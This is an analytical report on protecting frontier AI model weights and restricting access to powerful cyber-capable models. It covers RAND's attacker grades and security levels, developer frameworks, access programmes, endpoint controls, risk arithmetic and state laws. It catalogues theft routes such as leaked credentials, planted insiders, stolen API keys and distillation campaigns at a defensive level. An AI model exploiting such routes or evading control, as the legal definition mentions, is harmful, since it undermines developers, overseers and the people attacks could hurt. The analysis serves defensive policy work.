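How much protection a model needs depends on who might try to steal it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five grades and defined a security level for each. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from AI companies, and collected 38 methods of stealing weights. These "attack vectors" fall into nine categories, such as misusing credentials, tampering with suppliers' software, breaking into buildings and bribing staff.

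### Five grades of attacker

RAND calls the grades operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines each by the largest operation it includes.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
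| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | A crime syndicate, or an insider with less money but real access |
| OC4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | A leading state's ordinary operation |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | A leading state's top-priority operation |

Operations in the top two grades also have advantages that money alone doesn't buy. An OC4 operation has legal cover and can intercept communications, and an OC5 operation has expertise years ahead of public knowledge. The leading states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

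For each method, the experts estimated how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed in a single attempt on a technology company with ordinary security. RAND turned their opinions into scores from 1 to 5, each covering a range of 20 percentage points. "Success" means only that the attacker gets closer to the weights. The chances vary widely between methods, as these two examples show.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
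|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using exposed credentials | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an accomplice hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

Outsiders can find exposed credentials in places such as a supplier's leaked files, and even amateurs have a fair chance of exploiting them. If three amateurs each have a 50 per cent chance and act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 87.5 per cent. Getting an accomplice hired takes patience and a convincing cover story, so it is realistic mainly for states.

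RAND sets the levels largely by these scores, placing each defence in the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 for the method the defence is meant to stop. Defences against exposed credentials therefore begin at SL1, and those against planted employees at SL4. RAND writes that eight methods are feasible only for OC4 or OC5, but by its scores there are nine.

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about wiretaps, break-ins and spies. RAND warns that the scores may be too low for states in particular, because the public never learns of most of their operations.

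### What each level adds

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | OC2 | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3 | Central storage, access only through software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
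| SL4 | OC4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5 | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

The number of layers matters because a thief has to get through all of them. If an attacker gets past each layer one time in ten, two independent layers let through one attempt in 100, four let through one in 10,000, and eight let through one in 100 million. Real layers are rarely so independent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the attacker has recruited an administrator who can switch off every layer, the risk stays at 1 per cent or more, however many layers the company adds. Much of SL3 is therefore about reducing the number of people who can reach the weights.

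A model is also only as safe as its worst-protected copy. A developer might keep its own copy at SL4 and send another to a serving company, like Fireworks, that works at SL2. An attacker who can't steal the first copy can try to steal the second. RAND estimates that a crime syndicate has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of exploiting a less secure copy, and that a state has a chance of more than 80 per cent.

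### Choosing a level before and after release

The company in the earlier example finishes a model six months before releasing it. It can choose a level by asking who would want the weights and could use them. If the model has a trillion weights, a criminal group could run a compressed copy for under $400 a day, and would have it for 13 months before a model equally good at hacking was free to download. The company therefore needs at least SL3.

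A leading state can run about 100 ordinary operations a year and presumably uses them on its 100 most attractive targets. A company needs SL4 if its model is one of those targets, and SL5 if the model is one of the state's handful of top priorities. A year after the model's release, criminals can download an equally good one, so SL2 would probably be enough for the old weights.

The table compares RAND's budgets with the lead a theft would take away. It shows how much each month of lead in general ability would have to be worth to the thief for a successful operation to break even.

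| Budget of the operation | Theft six months before release (10 months of lead) | Theft on release day (4 months) | Theft a year after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (OC3) | $100,000 a month | $250,000 a month | No lead left to take |
| $10 million (OC4) | $1 million a month | $2.5 million a month | No lead left to take |
| $1 billion (OC5) | $100 million a month | $250 million a month | No lead left to take |

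Training such a model might cost $140 million on the earlier assumptions. An OC4 operation costs a fourteenth of that and, even with a 20 per cent chance of success, would save an average of $28 million for a thief who wanted to train a similar model. An OC5 operation costs seven times as much as the training run, so it makes sense only for a thief who values the lead itself very highly.

This comparison can be misleading because it treats a theft as a purchase. States reuse their hacking tools, as RAND points out, so one more operation may cost them far less than its full budget. A criminal group with $1 billion couldn't buy a state's legal cover or decades of preparation. A state might also decide against a cheap operation, because using a secret software flaw risks revealing the flaw.

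The budgets also don't measure harm to people outside the company. If a thief uses the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the harm. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore choose a lower security level than is best for the public.

### What developers promise

Developers set out their security promises in voluntary frameworks for managing severe risks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund.

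Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company promises to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections, called ASL-3, or improve them | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
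| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security of roughly SL4 |
| Fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious security research and complete logs of AI development, among other measures | Security of roughly SL4, with controls on every insider up to the chief executive |

Anthropic's ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3, despite the similar names. SL3 covers insiders such as a senior member of the research team. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3, along with insiders who work for a state.

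The last row of the table may soon apply, because Anthropic has told investors that it might imminently reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic would then recommend about SL4 for the industry, but it has not promised to reach that level unilaterally.

However, Anthropic has promised to delay development and deployment as needed if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, which could require SL4. The promise applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so it could lapse if a theft ended that lead.

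OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. Under the framework, OpenAI will not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model with "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, notes that High capability triggers security controls but that the framework did not yet specify the response to Critical capability.

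OpenAI had to work out that response in August 2026, while its model Astra was still unreleased. After a few days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model has that ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

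The next day OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for weights, tighter limits on network access, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the framework.

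These triggers depend on what a model can do, so they apply before release, but they can still come too late. Astra was just as dangerous a week before the tests, and anyone who had copied it then would still have it. A developer can avoid this problem only by predicting what a training run will produce and protecting the weights from the start.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework referred directly to RAND's levels. It recommended security at about SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and at about SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Meta made a weaker commitment in its framework of the same year, promising to protect models in its most dangerous category against theft only as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

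### Promises that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Williams and Freund explain that the new version drops this commitment and makes SL4 a recommendation for the industry. The company's existing protections remain.

Anthropic argues that if it paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

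This argument is stronger for some models than for others. If three companies have equally good models and each has a 20 per cent chance of losing one to a thief this year, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 49 per cent. If one company makes theft impossible, the chance falls only to 36 per cent, because the thief can still target the other two. But if one company has an unreleased model far ahead of the rest, a thief can't steal an equivalent elsewhere, so protecting the public depends almost entirely on that company's security.

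Anthropic's reason for leaving sophisticated insiders out of ASL-3 has a similar weakness. The company said its main concern about weapons was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. That is plausible for a released model. But the public can't jailbreak a model that only staff and partners can use, so insiders are a larger part of the danger before release.

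Williams and Freund first criticized the new policy but became more positive about it. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't follow. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could lead to very costly measures or even a pause. They value the new risk reports, which also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open.

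Their main remaining concern is that Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework". Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information.

There is little public evidence about which level any developer has reached. Many of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 understood that companies already had many of the measures for the lower levels. RAND does not treat its levels as a formal standard, so companies have no certificate to cite as proof. RAND has also studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security rules, and found that successful systems need security requirements, compliance checks, enforcement, and capable institutions with strong leadership. The AI companies' frameworks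 include some of the requirements but few independent checks.

### Is SL5 attainable?

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Existing products and standard methods could not protect a system connected to the internet from a determined and capable state, and a model has to be connected to serve customers. RAND recommended developing a secure hardware module for AI, which would hold the model's weights and answer requests without letting anyone copy the weights. Engineers had still not designed one when Gekker and colleagues surveyed experts in 2026.

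RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. It describes SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

As RAND describes it, reaching SL5 would mainly require a company to change how it works. The company would have to rethink how it builds data centres, strictly limit how anyone reaches the weights, and use hardware and software made by itself or by extremely reliable suppliers. It would probably also need help from national security agencies. Some of this could take years, so a company that wants SL5 for a model three years from now may have to start long before it knows what that model can do.

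Experts disagreed about whether the effort would be worthwhile. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The measures that would slow research most were the most controversial. Some experts wanted to cut access to the weights to a few tens of people, but others considered this unnecessary or impractical. Karnofsky also thinks SL5 is not currently possible, according to Williams and Freund, and stresses how much effort even ASL-3 took.

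If SL5 slowed a company's research by 10 per cent, the company would be about 1.2 months behind after a year. A theft six months before release reduces the company's lead in general ability by ten months. If SL5 would prevent such a theft, it is worth the delay as long as the theft would otherwise have at least a 12 per cent chance of happening that year. The case for SL5 is weaker if the company releases every model as soon as it is finished, because a theft would then reduce its lead by at most four months and would need at least a 30 per cent chance of happening to justify the delay.

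RAND's plan might slow developers less than critics fear, because researchers could still do most of what they need through software that makes the weights hard to copy. The weights would stay on an isolated network except when the company needs them to serve users.

Strong security could deter some states from stealing a model even if nothing can stop a top-priority operation. A state can carry out only a few such operations. If it has to use one on a model it could otherwise have stolen with an ordinary operation, it must give up another important target, and some states would decide the model was not worth that.

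According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, by April 2026 the company had chosen and begun two "moonshot" research projects to find ways of protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic treats the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than firm commitments.

### Protecting methods as well as weights

Even SL5 would not protect everything valuable a frontier company owns, because much of its lead comes from methods for building models. In July 2026 RAND extended its scale to these methods, which it calls algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on 20 experts to list 44 ways of stealing them. Six of these have no equivalent in the 2024 list, including getting an employee to reveal a method in conversation and reading it from someone's screen.

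The researchers defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same five grades of attacker. These add to the levels for weights, because someone who steals the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. A company can still choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods if it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights.

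A method is much harder to protect than a file of weights, partly because it is so small. The weights of a trillion-weight model take up nearly 700 million times as much space as a page of text, so a limit on outgoing data that delays a theft of weights for months would not delay the theft of a page at all. An employee can also remember an important method. Experts at RAND's workshop said that some of the most valuable methods could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

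Methods are also spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a company can't secure them in one place. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials, badly configured systems and careless former employees. They worried most about people revealing secrets, often by accident.

A stolen method can be worth more than a stolen model because it helps the thief build every later model. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance fell by half about every eight months. A stolen method equal to eight months of this progress would cut the cost of a $140 million training run to $70 million, and could save a similar share on later runs. But the thief needs chips, data and skilled staff to use the method, whereas someone with stolen weights can use the model straight away. A thief without those resources could still sell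 the method to someone who has them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues emphasise compartmentalisation most, dividing information so that few people know a complete method. At ISL3, companies formally classify their secrets and separate their networks. ISL4 and ISL5 could require shielded rooms, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on travel and remote work. These rules would disrupt research more than protecting weights does, because researchers make progress partly by sharing ideas. Anthropic took a small step in this direction in July 2026, when it changed its guarantee of unredacted risk reports to cover at least 200 employees rather than all staff with ordinary clearance.

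Releasing a model reveals some of the methods behind it, because outsiders can study its answers and speed. Before release, perhaps only the company's staff know these methods, so a leak lets competitors start copying them sooner.

### When an intruder needs only an endpoint

RAND's levels measure how well a developer protects its weights. The 2024 report deliberately leaves out tampering, outages and the misuse of legitimate endpoints, though it describes them as important. The edit to Grok's instructions and the suspension of Fable 5 therefore fall outside the scale.

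RAND's security levels concern the theft of model weights, so they don't cover most of what happened to Mythos Preview in April 2026. The outsiders were probably no more capable than OC2 attackers, but they could have received the same answers through a contractor's account even if Anthropic had protected the weights at SL5.

The scale counts distillation as a method of theft. In 2024 RAND estimated that distillation had a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success for OC3 and OC4 attackers and a 40 to 60 per cent chance for OC5, but noted that this could change very rapidly. SL3 limits how many requests someone can make with one credential. This would have done little against the campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026, because the copiers spread their requests over tens of thousands of accounts.

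A developer can also expose an unreleased model to more intruders without lowering the security level of its weights. Anthropic did not have to give the weights to any of the about 150 organisations it added to Glasswing, but each new account was another credential that an outsider might steal or borrow. Keeping the weights on an isolated network would not prevent that.

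## How developers decide who may use their strongest models

Even a developer that protects its weights well has to decide who may send requests to the model. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners itself. By October, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all running programmes that outsiders could apply to join, mostly for security work that the companies' models refuse to do for ordinary customers.

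### Programmes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, all of which include its Mythos models. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds writing exploits and attacking systems with their owners' permission. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews every application for it with the US government. In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data and several other uses, and keeps its biology safeguards on.

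OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives individuals and organisations fewer refusals from models such as GPT-6 Sol. Customers need Daybreak Red to get fewer refusals from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI normally gives Red only to organisations. Red members can also use models built for security work, but they need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

Google launched its Fairwind Program in September with more than 650 partners. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) explains that the program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used software. They get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model that finds and repairs software flaws.

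| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three | Individuals for Blue, organisations for both tiers | Governments and other organisations |
| Identity checks | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; registration details for organisations | Identity verification and a physical security key for individuals; a separate review for organisations | Background checks on organisations |
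| Records of use | Anthropic keeps data, with some exemptions | Membership brings no exemption from data retention | Partners must track their employees' access and use |
| Use for customers | Only with separate approval | Not allowed | No sharing or resale of access |

The companies rely partly on what applicants tell them. Anthropic asks organisations applying for its upper tiers to attest that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic's software can enforce some other rules, such as how soon a key expires, but it can't check the quality of a background check.

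### When the government screened the users

In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies on 26 June.

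OpenAI sent the government a list of names and got feedback on it. Its executives could not explain how officials reached their decisions, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI described the first users as customers the government had approved.

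Meanwhile CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official denied that the administration had given permission, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". That is legally correct, because President Trump's executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing. But two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would have serious consequences.

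Government screening can catch risks that a developer would miss, because the government may know that a customer has ties to a foreign intelligence service. However, approving a customer does not vet the employees who will use its accounts.

In August the administration agreed on a voluntary review process with the leading developers but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the government can examine a closed model for up to 30 days before release. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees have limited access. Limiting their access makes sense because they are most of an unreleased model's users.

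### Controls on an endpoint, from address to revocation

A request to a restricted model should have to pass several controls, and each of them stops a different kind of intruder.

An outsider needs a model's address to reach it, but hiding the address doesn't control access, because it keeps out only people who don't look for it. If a developer builds its addresses from one of 20 names, one of five version numbers and one of 30 dates, there are 3,000 possibilities, which a program making one guess a second can try in 50 minutes. A random 32-byte credential has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. A random address would also be harder to guess, but every user's software has to contain it, and it tends to end up in settings files and error logs. An address also doesn't identify who is using it, and the developer can't revoke it for one person without changing it for everyone.

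The user then has to prove their identity. A fake login page can capture a password, but a physical security key protects against this. The real site sends the key a random number, and the key signs it together with the address of the site the user is visiting. If that site is fake, the real one rejects the signature. For individual members, OpenAI requires at least one physical key whose secret nobody can copy off the device. A key does not stop a malicious member who seemed honest, or malware that takes over a session after login.

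Programs usually identify themselves with an API key, and anyone who sees the key can copy it. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace their keys at least every seven days. A thief who steals a key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, unless they can steal the next key the same way. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys in this tier. It recommends a system in which a program proves where it is running and receives a short-lived credential.

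Next, the server should check whether the account may use the requested model, so that a contractor can't reach models outside the job. OpenAI also accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, so a thief can use a stolen key only from inside the customer's network. The account check fails most easily when permissions are too broad. On Anthropic's Team plans, for example, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work.

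Limits on how much someone can use a model make it harder to copy the model or run up a huge bill, but they do little against someone who wants a few good answers. An intruder limited to 100 questions a day could still collect as many answers in ten days as the *s1* researchers used. Limits on what the model may be used for are harder to enforce, because a tester with permission to attack a bank types much the same requests as a criminal.

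A stronger way to limit what a model is used for is to stop users from questioning it directly. Since August, business customers have been able to submit their code for Claude Mythos 5 to scan, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains. They get back a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't ask the model to write an exploit. This greatly reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a dishonest customer might submit an open-source program that many other organisations run, and the suggested repairs would show where its flaws are.

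Monitoring can catch misuse that the earlier controls let through. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, its filters checked answers as the model wrote them and could pause a risky one until a larger model reviewed the conversation. Flagged requests could also lead to a review of the whole account. Monitoring works best against someone who keeps trying, and works badly where honest and malicious requests look alike, as in distillation, or where nobody keeps logs. Anthropic exempts some organisations from data retention, which protects their secrets but leaves less to investigate after a breach. It does not open its programme to most customers on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated flags.

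Finally, the owner can revoke access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw it at any time, and an individual can lose Daybreak by removing the required security key. An intruder keeps any saved answers, however, and revocation can't begin until somebody notices a problem. In April, Anthropic's response took only 90 minutes of the two weeks for which outsiders could reach Mythos Preview, so earlier detection would have shortened their access far more than faster revocation.

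Shared accounts undermine several of these controls. If 40 people use one login, the log shows the same name for all of them, so an investigator can't tell which of them sent a request, or whether it came from someone else who had learned the password. One person's burst of activity may disappear in the total. The owner can't remove one person without cutting off all 40, which gives it a reason to wait until it is sure. An employee who leaves keeps access until somebody changes the password, and the other 39 then need the new one. These are good reasons for Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* to require a separate login for each user.

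### The chance that at least one account fails

Even good controls fail occasionally, and a programme with many users gives them many chances to fail. Suppose 50 organisations each admit 40 people, so there are 2,000 accounts. Each account has a 0.1 per cent chance per month that its holder misuses it or an outsider takes it over. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a month is

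1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>2000</sup> ≈ 0.86,

or about 86 per cent. The average number of failures is two a month.

| Accounts | Monthly risk per account | At least one failure in a month | At least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (40 per organisation) | 0.1% | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| 250 (5 per organisation) | 0.1% | 22% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 18% | 91% |
| 250 | 0.01% | 2.5% | 26% |

Admitting an eighth as many people lowers the monthly risk about as much as making each account ten times safer. A developer probably needs to do both, and even then has about a one in four chance of a failure within a year. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access to 25. If 50 organisations filled those places and each account had a 0.1 per cent chance of failure per month, the monthly chance of at least one failure would be 98 per cent for Red Team Access and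 71 per cent for Specialized Access. At the same rate, a developer with as many partners as Google would face an 86 per cent chance if it admitted three people from each.

The 0.1 per cent rate is a guess. At that rate, we would expect four failures among 2,000 accounts in the two months after Glasswing began. The public knows of one incident, which came through a contractor rather than a partner. The rate may be too high, or nobody may have noticed the other failures.

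Treating the accounts as independent understates how large a single failure could be. If each organisation instead has one login system, which has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each month and exposes all 40 of its accounts when it does, the monthly chance of at least one failure is only 1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or 4.9 per cent. The average number of exposed accounts is still two a month, because each failure exposes 40 accounts rather than one.

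A fault at the developer could affect every organisation at once. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts after finding a technical problem in its own verification process. Partners can't bring the risk below the level set by a shared weakness like this, however few people they admit.

The calculation also treats all accounts as equally risky. Suppose 100 contractors' accounts each have a 1 per cent chance of failing and the other 1,900 each have a chance of about 0.05 per cent. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but removing the contractors would halve the expected number of failures. A developer therefore gains more by finding the riskiest accounts than by cutting every partner's allowance equally.

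### What restriction costs

Restricting a model also reduces the number of people who can find its faults. Suppose one user in 10,000 would find a particular weakness in the safeguards. With 2,000 users, the chance that at least one finds it is 18 per cent, and with 100,000 it is almost certain. Developers can partly make up for this by paying for tests. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on an older type of graphics chip to search for general ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, and also hired outside testers. But staff and contractors may not think of what an ordinary user would try, and OpenAI acknowledged that its tests could not represent every real use.

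Restriction also slows defenders who are left out. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that when Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way protects the most people per account, but it leaves out small hospitals and town water companies that run their own systems. Even at large institutions such as federal agencies, technology leaders told Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, that they had no clear direction on how to get the model.

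The newer programmes are easier to join. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and accepts volunteers who maintain open-source software. It also set aside $35 million in free usage to help secure such software. Red Team Access decisions are meant to take two weeks but have been taking longer because of high demand. Anthropic's public Fable models block professional biology questions, and the company is still setting up an access programme with the government for researchers who need a stronger model.

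Finally, whoever controls access can favour some organisations over others. A bank with early access can repair its systems before its competitors, and an AI company can lose customers if officials delay its model but not a rival's. In June, critics could already point to uneven treatment. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5-Cyber while Anthropic was under export controls. The OpenAI model scored 85.6 per cent on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. However, OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber only to approved customers, whereas Anthropic had released Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, to the public, and this difference weakens the evidence of favouritism.

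Without published rules, it is hard to tell whether officials were unfair. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the arrangement an informal licensing regime "with no consistent rules". At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration with concerns about its restrictions, according to The National (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to the August framework's "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The list of trusted partners is also secret, so a company left out can't compare itself with those that got in.

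### How long to keep a model restricted

The argument for restricting access is that defenders need time. In April, Anthropic argued that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI could advance substantially within months (Fortune, 2026). Flynn similarly describes early access as an "adaptation window" for defenders. This argument is convincing as long as attackers don't have comparable models.

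When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 preview, it argued that government screening should not become the norm because it keeps the best tools from defenders and others who need them. OpenAI makes money from wider access, but the argument is sound. A company choosing 20 or even 650 partners can't know who maintains every important program, and many of those people will never apply.

Since Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 in November, attackers have been able to download an equally capable open-weight model. Refusing Mythos 5 to a small security firm therefore hinders attackers much less than it did before, but it still leaves the firm with fewer tools. Nolan reports that the government's framework appears to leave out open-weight models, so it would do nothing to delay their catching up with restricted ones.

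Developers should therefore restrict a model most tightly when it is new and relax the rules as others catch up. OpenAI already does something similar. Its Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but only Red members get fewer from GPT-6.2 Astra. The government could follow the same principle by setting an end date for each restriction, publishing its criteria and letting rejected applicants appeal. It could do this without revealing its tests of a model's hacking skills, which it has better reason to keep secret.

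## What the law requires for unreleased weights

Developers adopted most of the protections described so far voluntarily. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require some of them by law. Trade secret law also gives owners remedies against thieves. The state laws require large developers to plan for a theft of weights, but seldom require them to report one.

### Three state laws

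California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later retraining (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI laws). A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company works to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

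SB 53 requires a company to keep to the security protections it describes, but doesn't set a security level. Weak protections can therefore comply, but a company that promises SL4 and delivers SL3 violates the law. A company may black out details in its description to protect its security or trade secrets, but must keep the full version for five years.

The law does not define "unreleased" weights. The term could mean the weights of a model that outsiders can't use, or any weights the owner hasn't published, including those of a model that customers use through an endpoint. The second reading makes more sense, because a theft can still do harm after customers have access to the model. Under either reading, the duty covers a model used only by the company's own staff.

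The duty to report is much narrower. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. Accessing, changing or exfiltrating weights without authorisation counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign state copied a complete unreleased model and nobody had been hurt yet, the developer would not have to report the theft under this clause.

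Another clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The clause applies only if the model itself gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control. Weights worth over $1 billion are property, but their theft by a person does not meet this condition. A fall in the developer's share price doesn't count as damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

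The deadline shortens to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under a literal reading, the shorter deadline helps little when weights are stolen, because the theft does not count as a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt.

New York nearly adopted a broader rule. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered theft of weights, accidental release and unauthorised access if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed that version in December but negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's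 definition instead, so the rule applies only after an injury.

Under the amended law, officials may not hear of a stolen model in time to warn the hospitals or banks it could be used to attack. One argument for the amended law's narrower rule is that officials could otherwise receive a report about every misused password, but the earlier version would have excluded most of those because it already required evidence of increased risk.

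Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, uses the same definition of an incident, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois does not require developers to publish a framework until 2028.

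| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework covering unreleased weights | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

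The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a New York or Illinois developer can't put off reporting until its investigation ends.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require them to stay on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

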